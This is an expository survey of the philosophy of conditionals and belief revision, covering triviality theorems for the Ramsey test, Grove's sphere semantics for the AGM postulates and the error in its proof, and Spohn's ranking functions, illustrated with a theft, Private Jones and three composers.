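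Olsen can infer from the gardener's guilt that the driver and the cook are both innocent. Her belief set therefore contains everything in Marsh's and everything in Nolan's, including their conditionals. Since revision is monotone, if she revised her beliefs by "the gardener is innocent", she would have to conclude that the cook is guilty, that the driver is guilty, and that only one suspect is guilty. These conclusions contradict each other, but the consistency condition requires her revised beliefs to be consistent, because "the gardener is innocent" is consistent.

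The theorem needs three mutually exclusive possibilities, each compatible with what the agent believes at the start. With only two suspects there would be no contradiction, because clearing the gardener would lead everyone to the same culprit.

The problem lies in the world where the gardener is guilty. Marsh accepts "if the gardener is innocent, the cook is guilty". If this is a proposition he believes, it is true in all his live worlds, including that one. Nolan accepts "if the gardener is innocent, the driver is guilty", which must be true there too. But Stalnaker's selection function selects only one world where the gardener is innocent. If the cook is guilty in that world, Marsh's conditional is true and Nolan's is false, although her evidence may be just as good as his. Stalnaker's theory avoids the contradiction because its conditionals do not satisfy the Ramsey test as a strict equivalence.

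The die example raised the same difficulty. When the antecedent is false at a world, which conditional an agent should accept depends both on the facts of that world and on which other worlds she leaves open.

### Conditionals without truth values

Ernest Adams avoided Lewis's theorem by denying that indicative conditionals are true or false. On his view, a speaker may assert "if A, then C" when the probability of C given A is high enough, but this is not the probability that any proposition is true. If A > C is not a proposition, there is no probability that A > C and C are both true, so we cannot take the average in step 3 of Lewis's proof.

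In *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test*, Levi (1988) gives the corresponding reply to Gärdenfors. He keeps the Ramsey test and preservation but rejects the assumption that belief sets contain conditionals. In his account, a person's belief set determines what she regards as a serious possibility. If she accepts "if A, then C", she judges that C's falsity would not be a serious possibility after she revised her beliefs to include A. This judgment depends on her belief set but is not a member of it.

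Levi's best argument uses statements about possibility rather than conditionals. Before Marsh hears anything about the gardener's guilt, he accepts "it is possible that the gardener is innocent". Suppose he then learns that the gardener is guilty. This news is compatible with his beliefs about the theft, but he has to give up the statement about possibility. If such statements belonged to belief sets, preservation would fail even without the Ramsey test. We should therefore either keep them out of belief sets or stop applying preservation to them, and it is reasonable to treat conditionals the same way.

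Leitgeb (2010), in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, supports this reply with models in which conditionals don't describe anything and the Ramsey test fully determines their role. Gärdenfors had presented his theorem as a choice between the Ramsey test and preservation, but both hold in these models, so we don't have to choose.

Denying that conditionals have truth conditions creates a problem when they occur inside other sentences. We usually explain the meaning of a complex sentence by starting from the truth conditions of its parts. Lewis objected that if conditionals have none, we have to start again for every sentence that contains one. Levi finds it puzzling that so many authors care about this, and offers rules for accepting some conditionals that contain other conditionals.

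Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, gives examples that make the problem harder to dismiss. Suppose seven of ten vases are fragile enough to break if dropped, and two of those seven are priceless. An earthquake may have knocked some of the ten vases to the floor. How confident should we be that vase eight is priceless if it broke if it was dropped? The answer seems to be 2/7, which we get by treating the inner conditional as an ordinary condition that some vases meet and others don't. Bacon also points out that we can often replace such a conditional with a single word. "If it breaks without deforming when stressed, it is unsuitable" means much the same as "if it is brittle, it is unsuitable", and nobody denies that "it is brittle" can be true.

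Levi could answer that these inner conditionals describe a physical disposition, which a vase has or lacks regardless of what anyone believes. That seems right about brittleness. But he would then have to say which conditionals describe dispositions and which express judgments of possibility, and we can't tell from their grammar.

### Giving up preservation

We could instead keep the Ramsey test and allow conditionals in belief sets, but weaken preservation. *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test* (Lindström and Rabinowicz 1992) investigates both this option and the opposite one, which keeps preservation and weakens the Ramsey test.

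Revision would still be monotone, so Olsen would have to accept whatever Marsh and Nolan conclude. Her beliefs can stay consistent only if at least one of them does not draw the obvious conclusion. Suppose it is Marsh. He has ruled out the driver and now learns that the gardener is innocent too, but he is not allowed to conclude that the cook did it. What he learned doesn't conflict with anything he believed, so he has no reason to doubt the driver's innocence. A theory on which he cannot reason this way is not a good theory of how to learn about a theft that has already happened.

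Levi gives a more general defence of preservation. He argues that every legitimate change of belief consists of steps that either add a belief and its consequences or remove a belief. If A is compatible with what an agent believes, she can simply add it, and removing any of her beliefs would lose information for no reason.

Giving up preservation can make sense for some subjects, such as changes in the world. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory of update, which covers such changes, satisfies a version of the Ramsey test, and it allows an agent to lose a belief even when the news is compatible with all her beliefs. But the conditionals that fit update are counterfactuals, so saving the Ramsey test this way would change which kind of conditional it is about.

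A milder proposal restricts preservation to beliefs that contain no conditionals. When Marsh learns that the gardener is guilty, he keeps his belief that the driver is innocent but may give up "if the gardener is innocent, the cook is guilty". This blocks the proof, because Olsen's belief set no longer has to contain Marsh's conditionals. The restriction also seems right in Marsh's case, at least if his evidence that the driver is innocent was weak.

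This proposal fits poorly with the view that a conditional is a fixed set of worlds. If Marsh believes the conditional, it is true in both his live worlds. Learning that the gardener is guilty removes one of them, and the conditional is still true in the other. He cannot stop believing a proposition by ruling out a world where it is true. To explain how he gives up the conditional, we must say either that it expresses no proposition or that it no longer expresses the same one.

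### A different proposition for each body of evidence

Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* takes up the last suggestion. Gärdenfors assumed that "if A, then C" expresses the same proposition relative to every belief set. If the proposition varies instead, Olsen can believe the proposition Marsh expressed without accepting Marsh's sentence, much as I can believe what you say when you tell me "I am hungry" without being hungry myself.

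This helps to explain how two detectives, Marsh and Nolan, can accept conditionals that seem to contradict each other without either making a mistake. Suppose the gardener is guilty, and each detective has excellent evidence. Marsh says that if the gardener is innocent, the cook did it, and Nolan says that if the gardener is innocent, the driver did it. Allan Gibbard described standoffs of this kind, and Bacon mentions explaining them as one attraction of letting the proposition vary with the evidence.

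Lewis's proof also requires "if A, then C" to express the same proposition throughout. In step 1 we apply the thesis to someone who has learned C, and in step 4 to someone who has not. If the conditional expresses different propositions for these two people, we cannot combine the results.

Bacon replaces Stalnaker's thesis with a weaker one. Let A →E C be the proposition that "if A, then C" expresses when the relevant evidence is E. The weaker thesis requires an agent's probability for A →E C to equal her probability for C given A only when E is her total evidence.

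He tests this with a car that drives until it runs out of fuel, somewhere between 0 and 100 miles away. Bob thinks every distance is equally likely. Alice starts with the same probabilities, but searches the last 30 miles of the road and finds no car. Both consider the conditional "if the car went at least 50 miles, it went exactly 60". Counting in whole miles, Bob has 50 possibilities and Alice has 20, so he gives the conditional a probability of 1/50 and she gives it 1/20.

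Alice and Bob cannot be judging the same proposition. Bob thinks there is a 7/10 chance that the car went no more than 70 miles, and on that condition he would agree with Alice's 1/20. If they were judging the same proposition, his probability for it would have to be at least 7/10 × 1/20, or 7/200, which is more than 1/50. Bacon's weaker thesis yields the right probability for each of them and avoids the contradiction.

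In another of Bacon's examples, a fair coin was probably not flipped today, and Alice will hear about it only if it was flipped and landed tails. Bob wonders whether she would speak truly if she said "if it was flipped, it landed heads". He reasons that she would, unless she had heard that it landed tails. If the chance of a flip was 1 in 10, his probability for the proposition she would express is 0.95, although his probability for heads given a flip is 1/2. Bacon admits that these judgments are difficult, because hearing Alice say the sentence would change Bob's evidence.

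Van Fraassen had already shown in 1976 that the thesis can hold for any one suitable probability function, even for conditionals inside other conditionals. But his construction has to be redone whenever the person learns something, and the proposition a conditional expresses depends on her exact probabilities. Bacon objects that a tiny change in someone's confidence should not change what her words mean. This dependence on exact probabilities would also make it hard for others to know what she had said. In Bacon's account, the proposition depends only on what the speaker's evidence would be in each world. Bob can therefore know which proposition Alice expresses without knowing whether she has heard about the coin.

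Bacon proves that his thesis is consistent, but he has to give up CSO, an axiom that Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics share. Under CSO, if A and D would each hold given the other, then whatever holds given A holds given D. Adding CSO to Bacon's system turns it back into C2. Without CSO, his selection function therefore cannot choose worlds by similarity. Bacon welcomes this, since several philosophers have proposed counterexamples to CSO.

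The loss matters more for the comparison with belief, because conditional belief obeys the same principle. If all the most plausible A-worlds are D-worlds, and all the most plausible D-worlds are A-worlds, then the two sets of most plausible worlds are the same, and the agent believes the same things given A as given D. So a conditional proposition can match an agent's conditional probabilities, but its logic then lacks a principle that holds for conditional belief and for Stalnaker's and Lewis's conditionals.

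### The static reading

The logic of conditional belief avoids both theorems without assigning a meaning to "if". In Board's language, B^A C is an ordinary formula, true at some worlds and false at others, and the agent can have beliefs about it. But it is about the agent rather than the gardener or the die. It describes how she is disposed, before learning anything, to change her beliefs. Logicians call this the static reading.

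Board observes that we can avoid triviality as long as we do not accept the following equivalence as an axiom:

B^A B^C D ⇔ B^(A and C) D

He calls this the Ramsey test, although it differs in form from Gärdenfors's condition. It resembles the rule that Stalnaker rejected in 1970, P(A > C | D) = P(C | A and D), and it fails for the same reason. Let A be "the gardener is guilty" and C be "the gardener is innocent". A and C cannot both be true, so given both, Olsen believes every D. By the equivalence, given that the gardener is guilty, she believes that she believes every D given that he is innocent. But she already believes that he is guilty, so conditioning on his guilt changes nothing. She therefore believes unconditionally that she believes every D given his innocence. If she is right about her own dispositions, she has no coherent beliefs under any supposition that she takes to be false.

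What we get instead depends on how well agents know their own minds. Board considers two principles of introspection. If the agent believes D given C, then she believes that she does, whatever else we suppose. If she does not believe D given C, then she believes that she does not, again whatever else we suppose. In symbols:

- B^C D ⇒ B^A B^C D
- ¬B^C D ⇒ B^A ¬B^C D

A is conceivable for an agent if it is true in at least one of the worlds that her plausibility order ranks, even if she is sure that A is false. When A is conceivable, the two principles reduce B^A B^C D to B^C D. By the first principle, B^C D implies B^A B^C D. For the converse, suppose that B^A B^C D is true but B^C D is false. Then B^A ¬B^C D is true by the second principle, so given A, the agent believes both that she believes D given C and that she doesn't. This is impossible when A is conceivable. If A is inconceivable,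 the reduction fails, because she believes everything given A.

Suppose that Olsen finds it most plausible that the gardener is guilty, next the cook, and last the driver. Given that the cook is innocent, she believes that the gardener is guilty. By the reduction, it is also true that, given that the gardener is innocent, Olsen believes that, given that the cook is innocent, she believes the gardener is guilty. The inner part describes her present dispositions, which do not change just because she supposes something. The sentence would sound absurd as a description of what she would think after learning that the gardener was innocent. To find out what she believes given that both men are innocent, we need a different formula, with the condition "the gardener is innocent and the cook is innocent", and under that condition she believes that the driver is guilty.

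This reading avoids Gärdenfors's contradiction. At the start, Marsh finds the three suspects equally plausible. Given that the gardener is innocent, he does not believe that the cook is guilty, and he knows this by introspection. Given that the driver is innocent too, he does believe that the cook is guilty. But the formula for his belief given only the gardener's innocence still describes his original dispositions, and it remains false. So Marsh never acquires a new conditional proposition that Olsen would have to share. The Ramsey test holds for Marsh's initial beliefs, because he believes B^A C exactly when B^A C is true, but it does not hold for the beliefs he would have after learning something.

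Friedman and Halpern had avoided triviality by using one language for facts that agents can learn and another for what they believe, so that agents could not learn about beliefs. Board shows that this separation is unnecessary. He also thinks it is undesirable, because people often pay consultants for their opinions, and courts learn the opinions of expert witnesses. But his own language has no formula for what an agent believes after learning first A and then C. Describing those beliefs would require a new plausibility order after the agent learns A, and his models do not supply one.

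An introspective agent therefore believes the proposition B^A C exactly when she believes C given A. But this proposition is not the meaning of "if A, then C". When Marsh says that if the gardener is innocent, the cook did it, Nolan can disagree without doubting that Marsh has this conditional belief. Levi makes the same point about "it is possible that", which he says expresses the speaker's attitude without stating that the speaker has it.

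## Grove's spheres around a set of beliefs

The formula B^A C describes what an agent believes given A, but not what a rational agent should believe. In 1985, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed rules for the latter, known as the AGM postulates. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, proved that the postulates fit Lewis's spheres exactly, provided that we put all the agent's live worlds at the centre instead of the single actual world. Grove took the spheres from Lewis's *Counterfactuals*, one of only four works he cites.

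### The eight postulates

The AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from the sentences in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Levi took K to contain everything the agent is committed to believing, whether or not she actually believes it. Here K contains no conditionals, so Gärdenfors's impossibility theorem does not apply.

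An agent can add A to her beliefs in two ways. Expansion, written K+A, adds A and everything that follows from K and A together, and removes nothing. If K already contains ¬A, then K+A is contradictory and so contains every sentence. Revision, written K\*A, also adds A, but it gives up old beliefs where this is necessary to avoid a contradiction. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, lists the postulates for revision in this order:

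| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure | K\*A contains all its logical consequences. | The result is a belief set. |
| 2. Success | A ∈ K\*A | The agent believes A afterwards. |
| 3. Inclusion | K\*A ⊆ K+A | She adds nothing that does not follow from A and her old beliefs. |
| 4. Preservation | If ¬A ∉ K, then K ⊆ K\*A. | If A is compatible with her beliefs, she keeps them all. |
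| 5. Congruence | If A and D are logically equivalent, then K\*A = K\*D. | The wording of A does not matter. |
| 6. Consistency | If A is consistent, then so is K\*A. | She never contradicts herself unless A does. |
| 7. Conjunction 1 | K\*(A ∧ D) ⊆ (K\*A)+D | What she believes given A and D follows from D and what she believes given A. |
| 8. Conjunction 2 | If ¬D ∉ K\*A, then (K\*A)+D ⊆ K\*(A ∧ D). | If D is compatible with what she believes given A, she keeps all of that given A and D. |

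By postulates 3 and 4, revision is the same as expansion whenever A is compatible with K. Postulates 7 and 8 extend this to beliefs given A. If D is compatible with K\*A, then to find what the agent believes given A and D, we expand K\*A by D. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* points out that none of the postulates follows from the others.

Several of the postulates have counterparts in Lewis's logic. Postulate 2 corresponds to ID, the axiom A □→ A. Postulate 8 corresponds to CV, which lets us add C to an antecedent unless C would have been false. In *Counterfactuals*, a report on how computers could use such sentences, Ginsberg (1984) lists nine axioms for Lewis's logic that Gärdenfors had published in 1978, the last of which is CV. Postulates 3 and 4 replace centring, which does not carry over because an agent's beliefs are usually compatible with more than one world.

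Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson described revision as two steps. The agent first removes enough beliefs that she no longer believes ¬A, and then expands by A. She should remove as little as possible, but there are often several ways to do this. To accept that the army sent Jones, for example, the observer could give up either her belief about the army's rule or her opinion that Jones is a coward.

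Each option adds one world to w1, the only world her beliefs allow. Keeping the rule adds w2, where Jones is brave and stands firm, and keeping her opinion of him adds w3, where he runs away. Each way of removing as little as possible from K matches exactly one world where A is true, so an agent who ranks the sets of beliefs she might keep is in effect ranking worlds. Makinson's review of Grove's paper identifies this correspondence as the central link between the two theories.

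### A set of worlds at the centre

For Grove, a possible world is a maximal consistent set of sentences, which contains either each sentence or its negation. The live worlds are those where every sentence in K is true. Grove's spheres must satisfy four conditions:

1. Of any two spheres, one lies inside the other.
2. The live worlds form a sphere, which lies inside all the others.
3. The set of all worlds is a sphere.
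4. If A is consistent, then there is a smallest sphere that contains an A-world.

To revise by A, we find this smallest sphere. The agent then believes whatever is true in all the A-worlds in it.

Condition 4 is the limit assumption, which Lewis rejected for counterfactuals. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* explains that if there were more and more plausible A-worlds without end, none would be the most plausible, and the agent would trivially believe every sentence, which violates postulate 6. The assumption is also easier to accept for Grove's worlds. Any set of sentences from which no contradiction can be proved, such as those Lewis suggested adding as limits, is part of a maximal consistent set and therefore true in one of Grove's worlds.

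Suppose the observer's spheres are {w1}, {w1, w2, w4} and the set of all four worlds. In w4 Jones is brave but the army did not send him. To revise by "the army sent Jones", she looks for the smallest sphere that contains w2 or w3, the worlds where the army sent him. That sphere is {w1, w2, w4}. It contains w2 but not w3, so she concludes that Jones is brave and stood firm.

Now consider a second observer who also believes that the army did not send Jones, but has no opinion about whether he is a coward. Her live worlds are w1 and w4, so her spheres are {w1, w4}, {w1, w2, w4} and the set of all four worlds. The table gives the live worlds of both observers after each revision:

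| New belief | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| The army sent Jones. | w2 | w2 |
| Jones is brave. | w2, w4 | w4 |
| Jones is a coward. | w1 | w1 |
| Jones ran away under fire. | w3 | w3 |

When the first observer accepts that Jones is brave, she has to give up an old belief, and she no longer has an opinion about whether the army sent him. The second observer only expands her beliefs, and she still believes that the army didn't send him.

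No single world could be the second observer's centre. If it were w1, she would believe that Jones is a coward, and if it were w4, she would believe that he is brave. Giving each of her live worlds its own spheres and combining the results would be updating rather than revision. With Jones's character held fixed, updating would take her from w1 to w3 and from w4 to w2, leaving her with no opinion about whether he ran away. Revision uses one ranking for the whole set of live worlds, and in hers w2 comes before w3 because she trusts the army's rule.

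### Why postulates 7 and 8 produce nested spheres

Grove proved that every system of spheres around the live worlds gives a way of revising K that satisfies the eight postulates, and that every way of revising K that satisfies them comes from such a system.

For the first direction, the interesting cases are postulates 7 and 8. Let S be the smallest sphere containing an A-world, and suppose D is true in some of the A-worlds in S. Then S is also the smallest sphere containing a world where A and D are both true. So after the agent revises by "A and D", the worlds compatible with her beliefs are the A-worlds in S where D is true, as the two postulates require.

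For the converse, we start with a way of revising K and construct the spheres. We say a revision by A selects the worlds where everything in K\*A is true. For simplicity, suppose there are finitely many worlds, so that each set of them is expressed by some sentence. By postulates 2 and 6, a revision by a consistent A selects at least one world, and only A-worlds. If D is true in some of these worlds, then a revision by "A and D" selects all the D-worlds among them by postulate 7, and no other worlds by postulate 8. We call this the narrowing rule.

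We now count w as at least as plausible as u if a revision by the proposition {w, u} selects w. It must select at least one of them, so we can compare any two worlds. We still have to show that the comparisons are transitive. Suppose that w is at least as plausible as u, and u at least as plausible as v. A revision by {w, u, v} selects at least one of the three:

- If it selects v, it also selects u. Otherwise, by the narrowing rule, a revision by {u, v} would select only v.
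- If it selects u, it also selects w. Otherwise a revision by {w, u} would select only u.

It therefore selects w in every case. By the narrowing rule, a revision by {w, v} also selects w, so w is at least as plausible as v.

For each world, we then draw a sphere containing every world at least as plausible as that one. These spheres nest because the order is complete and transitive, and the live worlds come first by postulates 3 and 4. The order of worlds in Stalnaker's theory came from a similar argument, except that his selection function allowed no ties.

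### The error in Grove's proof

In 1996, Priest, Surendonk and Tanaka reported an error in Grove's proof of the first direction. Priest and Tanaka explain in *On an Error in Grove's Proof* (1997) that the error occurs where Grove checks postulate 7, and that the proof for postulate 8 has a similar problem. Grove takes a set of worlds, collects the sentences true in all of them, and assumes that no other world makes all those sentences true.

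This assumption is false if the language has infinitely many basic sentences. Only the logical truths are true throughout the set of all worlds except one, because any other sentence is false in more than one world. But the logical truths are also true in the missing world. Huber makes the same assumption in his survey, sixteen years after Priest and Tanaka's note. Kocurek's objection to the completeness proofs for C2 also depends on sets of worlds that correspond to no sentence.

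There are two ways to repair the proof. The first, which Grove suggested in correspondence, is to keep using the set of A-worlds in the smallest sphere instead of replacing it with sentences. This relies on the fact that, for any set of worlds, adding D to the sentences true throughout the set has the same result as removing the worlds where D is false and collecting the sentences true throughout the rest. To prove this, we have to infer C from D and D ⊃ C, an inference that some nonclassical logics reject.

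The second repair requires that a single sentence express each sphere. Grove's original argument then works even for those logics. Priest and Tanaka find this requirement plausible if the spheres represent theories that a finite agent could use. In classical logic the first repair is enough, so Grove's theorem is correct as he stated it.

### Entrenchment and comparative possibility

We can also rank sentences instead of worlds. Gärdenfors and Makinson call one belief more entrenched than another if the agent is less willing to give it up. With spheres, C is more entrenched than A if C is true at every world in some sphere and A is false at one or more of those worlds. The first observer's belief that Jones is a coward is true throughout the sphere {w1} but not throughout the larger sphere {w1, w2, w4}. Her belief in the army's rule is true throughout both, so it is more entrenched.

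This is Lewis's comparative possibility applied to negations, since C is more entrenched than A exactly when ¬A is more possible than ¬C.

His definition of the counterfactual carries over in the same way. If A is possible, A □→ C is true when "A and C" is more possible than "A and not C". In *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991) put C in K\*A exactly when A ⊃ C is more entrenched than A ⊃ ¬C. The two conditions are the same, because "A and C" is the negation of A ⊃ ¬C, and "A and not C" is the negation of A ⊃ C. For example, "the army sent Jones ⊃ he is brave" is true throughout the observer's second sphere, while "the army sent Jones ⊃ he is a coward" is false at w2, so she believes that he is brave given that the army sent him.

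Huber illustrates entrenchment with Sophia, who believes that it will be sunny on Wednesday, more firmly that it will rain on Tuesday, and most firmly that weather forecasts are always reliable. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She has to give up either the sunny Wednesday or the reliability of forecasts, and she gives up the sunny Wednesday because she believes it less firmly. The postulates determine what she should believe now but do not give her a new ranking for the next time she has to revise her beliefs.

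A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part, so entrenchment should not be read as probability. If I am nearly certain of each of a thousand independent claims, I should still doubt that all of them are true. Lindström and Rabinowicz therefore warn that their axiom for conjunctions would be absurd for probabilities.

### Three composers

Grove's spheres, like Lewis's, do not allow incomparable worlds. An example about composers, which Lin traces back to Quine, challenges this. Ginsberg adapted Quine's version in 1986, and both used it to discuss counterfactuals. Stalnaker (1994) applied it to nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can overturn an earlier conclusion. He considered two conceptions of such reasoning, one of which treats it as belief revision.

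Strasser and Antonelli (2019), in *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, present the case of an agent who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Let A be "Verdi and Bizet are compatriots" and D be "Verdi and Satie are compatriots". Given A, she no longer has an opinion about whether Verdi and Bizet are both French or both Italian, but she still believes that Satie is French. D is compatible with these beliefs, since Verdi may be French, so by postulate 8 she should believe that Satie is French given both A and D. But A and D together imply that all three composers have the same nationality, and Stalnaker thinks she may then have no opinion about which.

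Lin gives an order of worlds that produces these judgments. It ranks one world above another if the initial beliefs that are false in the first are only some of those that are false in the second. A is true in four worlds, named here by the nationalities of Verdi, Bizet and Satie in that order:

| World | Initial beliefs that are false there | Is D true? |
|---|---|---|
| FFF | Verdi | yes |
| IIF | Bizet | no |
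| FFI | Verdi and Satie | no |
| III | Bizet and Satie | yes |

FFF is more plausible than FFI, and IIF is more plausible than III. So given A, the agent leaves open only FFF and IIF, and Satie is French in both. Given A and D, only FFF and III remain. Neither is more plausible than the other, so she has no opinion about whether Satie is French.

We cannot get this result by treating the incomparable worlds as ties. If FFF were tied with both IIF and III, then IIF and III would be tied with each other, but IIF is more plausible than III. Pollock's electrical circuit poses a similar problem for CV.

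One could defend postulate 8 by saying that the agent is irrational. Lin mentions this defence without developing it, but there is a good argument for it. The agent was wrong only about Verdi if all three composers are French, but wrong about both Bizet and Satie if all three are Italian. One mistake is normally more plausible than two, so she should conclude that they are all French.

She might reply that she was surer about Verdi than about the other two, so that III is just as plausible as FFF. But IIF is more plausible than III, so it would also be more plausible than FFF. Given A alone, she would conclude that Verdi and Bizet are both Italian. D would contradict her beliefs given A, so postulate 8 would not apply. So if she can compare all these worlds, she has no counterexample.

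Lin's order also has an odd consequence. Suppose the agent has accepted A and wonders whether Verdi and Satie are compatriots. If they are, FFF and III remain. If they are not, IIF and FFI remain, which are also incomparable. In either case she would stop believing that Satie is French, and she can work this out before she hears the answer.

To rule this out, we can require disjunctive rationality: whatever an agent believes given "A or D", she also believes given A or given D. This condition doesn't require every pair of worlds to be comparable. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) obtains it from interval orders, in which each world has a range of plausibility, and one world is more plausible than another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

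Lin's other defence is that the story misdescribes what the agent learns. Nobody simply receives the information that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. The agent might hear it from a music teacher, or see a chart with both composers coloured red and no key. A defender of the postulates hopes that the counterexample will disappear once we describe her evidence properly. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, give a similar diagnosis of an alleged counterexample to a rule for repeated revision.

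This defence is weaker because it relies on every fuller version of the story agreeing with the postulates. Lin also raises a problem for such strict views of information in a related case. If the agent learns only that the teacher said something, we could just as well insist that she learns only that the teacher uttered certain words. But then hardly any new information would contradict earlier information, and a theory of how to handle such contradictions would rarely apply.

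The best case against postulate 8 is therefore an agent who has no view about whether one mistake about Verdi is more plausible than two about Bizet and Satie. Rationality does not obviously require her to have one. Lin describes a weaker system for such agents, which keeps postulates 1, 2, 5 and 6 and replaces the rest with two rules. If she believes D given A, then everything she believes given A she also believes given "A and D". And if she believes C given A and also given D, then she believes C given "A or D". These rules fit orders that may leave worlds incomparable, much as Burgess's general logic for conditionals does.

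### More than one way to revise

Lindström and Rabinowicz also allow incomparable options, but they give up a different assumption, the AGM theory's assumption that there is always exactly one revision of K by A. They allow several, all equally reasonable.

Lindström and Rabinowicz start from entrenchment but drop the requirement that any two sentences be comparable. A fallback theory is what remains of the agent's beliefs after she discards those that are not entrenched enough. Each of Grove's spheres represents a fallback theory, and because the spheres are nested, the theories are too. If some beliefs are incomparable, the theories may overlap without nesting, so Lindström and Rabinowicz draw them as ellipses instead of circles. To revise by A, the agent moves to a fallback theory that allows A and gives up no more than necessary, and then adds A. There may be more than one such theory.

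In the composers example, suppose the agent's beliefs about the three composers are incomparable. Given A, she can either keep her beliefs about Verdi and Satie and conclude that Bizet is Italian, or keep her beliefs about Bizet and Satie and conclude that all three composers are French. The trouble arose because D was left open. Neither revision leaves it open, since D contradicts her beliefs after the first and she already believes D after the second.

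Lindström and Rabinowicz can therefore keep a version of postulate 8. If H is one possible revision by A, and D is compatible with H, then H+D is a possible revision by "A and D". In the example, the agent may conclude from A and D that all three composers are French, or she may rely only on her belief about Verdi and conclude that all three are Italian. The beliefs common to all the possible revisions again match Stalnaker's judgments, since Satie is French on both revisions by A but not on both revisions by "A and D".

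Lindström and Rabinowicz also prove that any incomplete ranking of sentences consists of the comparisons shared by all the rankings in some set of complete rankings. Stalnaker had treated ties between worlds in a similar way, by allowing several selection functions. But Lindström and Rabinowicz doubt that a set of complete rankings describes the agent any better than an incomplete one does. The set might mean that she wavers between the rankings, or that her state of belief is indeterminate. In the second case, they think we might as well say that her ranking is incomplete.

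Lindström and Rabinowicz's theory does not yet have an equivalent of Grove's theorem. Every incomplete ranking gives revisions that satisfy their axioms, but some revisions that satisfy the axioms do not come from any ranking. For example, the axioms permit an agent to fall back further than she needs to. They left open how to strengthen the axioms to exclude such revisions. The problem does not arise when there is always exactly one possible revision, because the axioms are then equivalent to the AGM postulates.

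## Ranking functions and plausibility measures

Grove's spheres determine what an agent believes after one revision, but not how she orders the worlds afterwards. Spohn's *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) assigns numbers to the worlds instead of only ordering them, which allows any number of revisions.

### After the first revision

The observer of Private Jones ranks w1 first, where he is a coward who stays at home. She then ranks w2, where he is brave and stands firm in battle, and w4, where he is brave and stays at home. She ranks w3 last, where he is a coward who runs away after the army sends him to battle. When she learns that the army sent Jones, w2 becomes the only world compatible with her beliefs. Suppose she then learns that he is a coward. She could conclude that he ran away, as in w3, or that the army never sent him, as in w1. The AGM postulates allow either conclusion because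 they don't determine how her old ranking carries over to her new beliefs.

Spohn considered two rules for reordering the worlds. A bold rule puts every world where the news is true ahead of every world where it is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. After the news that the army sent Jones, her order is w2, w3, w1, w4, so when she learns that he is a coward, she concludes that he ran away. A cautious rule moves to the front only the most plausible of the worlds where the news is true. This gives the order w2, w1, w4, w3, so when she learns that he is a coward, she concludes that the army did not send him.

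Spohn found both rules too extreme. The bold rule suits only news that is practically certain. Under the cautious rule, the agent stops believing the news as soon as anything she came to believe with it turns out false.

Both rules also lose information. An observer who had originally put w4 ahead of w2 would end up with the same order as ours. If the report about Jones turned out to be wrong, we could not tell from the new order which of the two old orders to restore.

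Both rules also give too much weight to the order in which information arrives. Suppose a newcomer has never heard of the army's rule and finds all four worlds equally plausible. One source tells her that the army sent Jones, and another that he is brave. Later she learns that exactly one of these reports is false. Under the bold rule she trusts the report she heard last, and under the cautious rule the one she heard first. Spohn thought that the order should normally make no difference when pieces of information are compatible and accumulate.

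He concluded that a bare order of worlds leaves out how firmly the agent accepts new information and how far apart the worlds are.

### Ranks of disbelief

A ranking function κ gives each world a number, called its rank, which measures how strongly the agent disbelieves that it is the actual world. At least one world must have rank 0, and the worlds with rank 0 are the agent's live worlds. Spohn allowed infinite ordinal numbers as ranks, but whole numbers are enough for Jones.

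The rank of a proposition is the rank of its lowest-ranked world. Spohn compared propositions to teams in a race, where each team does as well as its best member. With probability, by contrast, every world in a proposition adds to the proposition's total.

The agent believes A if κ(not-A) is above 0, and the value of κ(not-A) is the firmness of her belief. If κ(A) is 0, she does not disbelieve A, but she need not believe it either, since κ(not-A) may also be 0.

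The conditional rank of C given A is

κ(C | A) = κ(A and C) − κ(A)

This resembles conditional probability, with subtraction in place of division. The agent believes C given A if κ(not-C | A) is above 0.

Let the ranks of w1, w2, w3 and w4 be 0, 1, 2 and 1, which give the observer's order. The army sent Jones in w2 and w3, so "the army sent Jones" has rank 1. The only world where he was sent and ran away is w3, so given that the army sent him, "he ran away" has rank 2 − 1 = 1. This is above 0, so given that the army sent him, she believes that he did not run away.

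To revise by A with firmness x, we shift the ranks of all the A-worlds by one amount, so that the lowest becomes 0, and the ranks of all the other worlds by another, so that the lowest becomes x. The differences in rank within each group stay the same, because the new information is only about A.

| World | Jones | Before | Given "sent" | After revising with firmness 1 | After revising with firmness 2 |
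|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | coward, not sent | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
| w2 | brave, sent, stands firm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w3 | coward, sent, runs away | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w4 | brave, not sent | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the observer now learns that Jones is a coward. If she accepted the earlier report with firmness 1, w1 and w3 both have rank 1, and she has no opinion about whether the army sent him. If the firmness was 2, w3 has the lower rank, and she concludes that the army broke its rule and he ran away. If we allow fractions and the firmness was 1/2, w1 has the lower rank, and she gives up the report. The bold and cautious rules each forced one of these answers, but with ranking functions her conclusion depends on how much she trusted her source.

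The problems of lost information and order disappear too. If the observer accepted the report with firmness 1 and now revises by "the army did not send Jones", also with firmness 1, she gets back her original ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 1. If the newcomer accepts both of her reports with firmness 1, then w2 has rank 0, w3 and w4 have rank 1, and w1 has rank 2, whichever report came first. If she then learns that one report is false, she has no opinion about which. If she had accepted the report about the army with firmness 2, she would still believe it.

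Revising with firmness 0 leaves the agent with no opinion about A, so the same operation covers giving up a belief. It can also strengthen or weaken a belief she already has. But it does not explain why she accepts a report with firmness 1 rather than 2. Spohn held that a theory of rational revision describes only how the rest of her beliefs should adjust once experience has changed her attitude to A.

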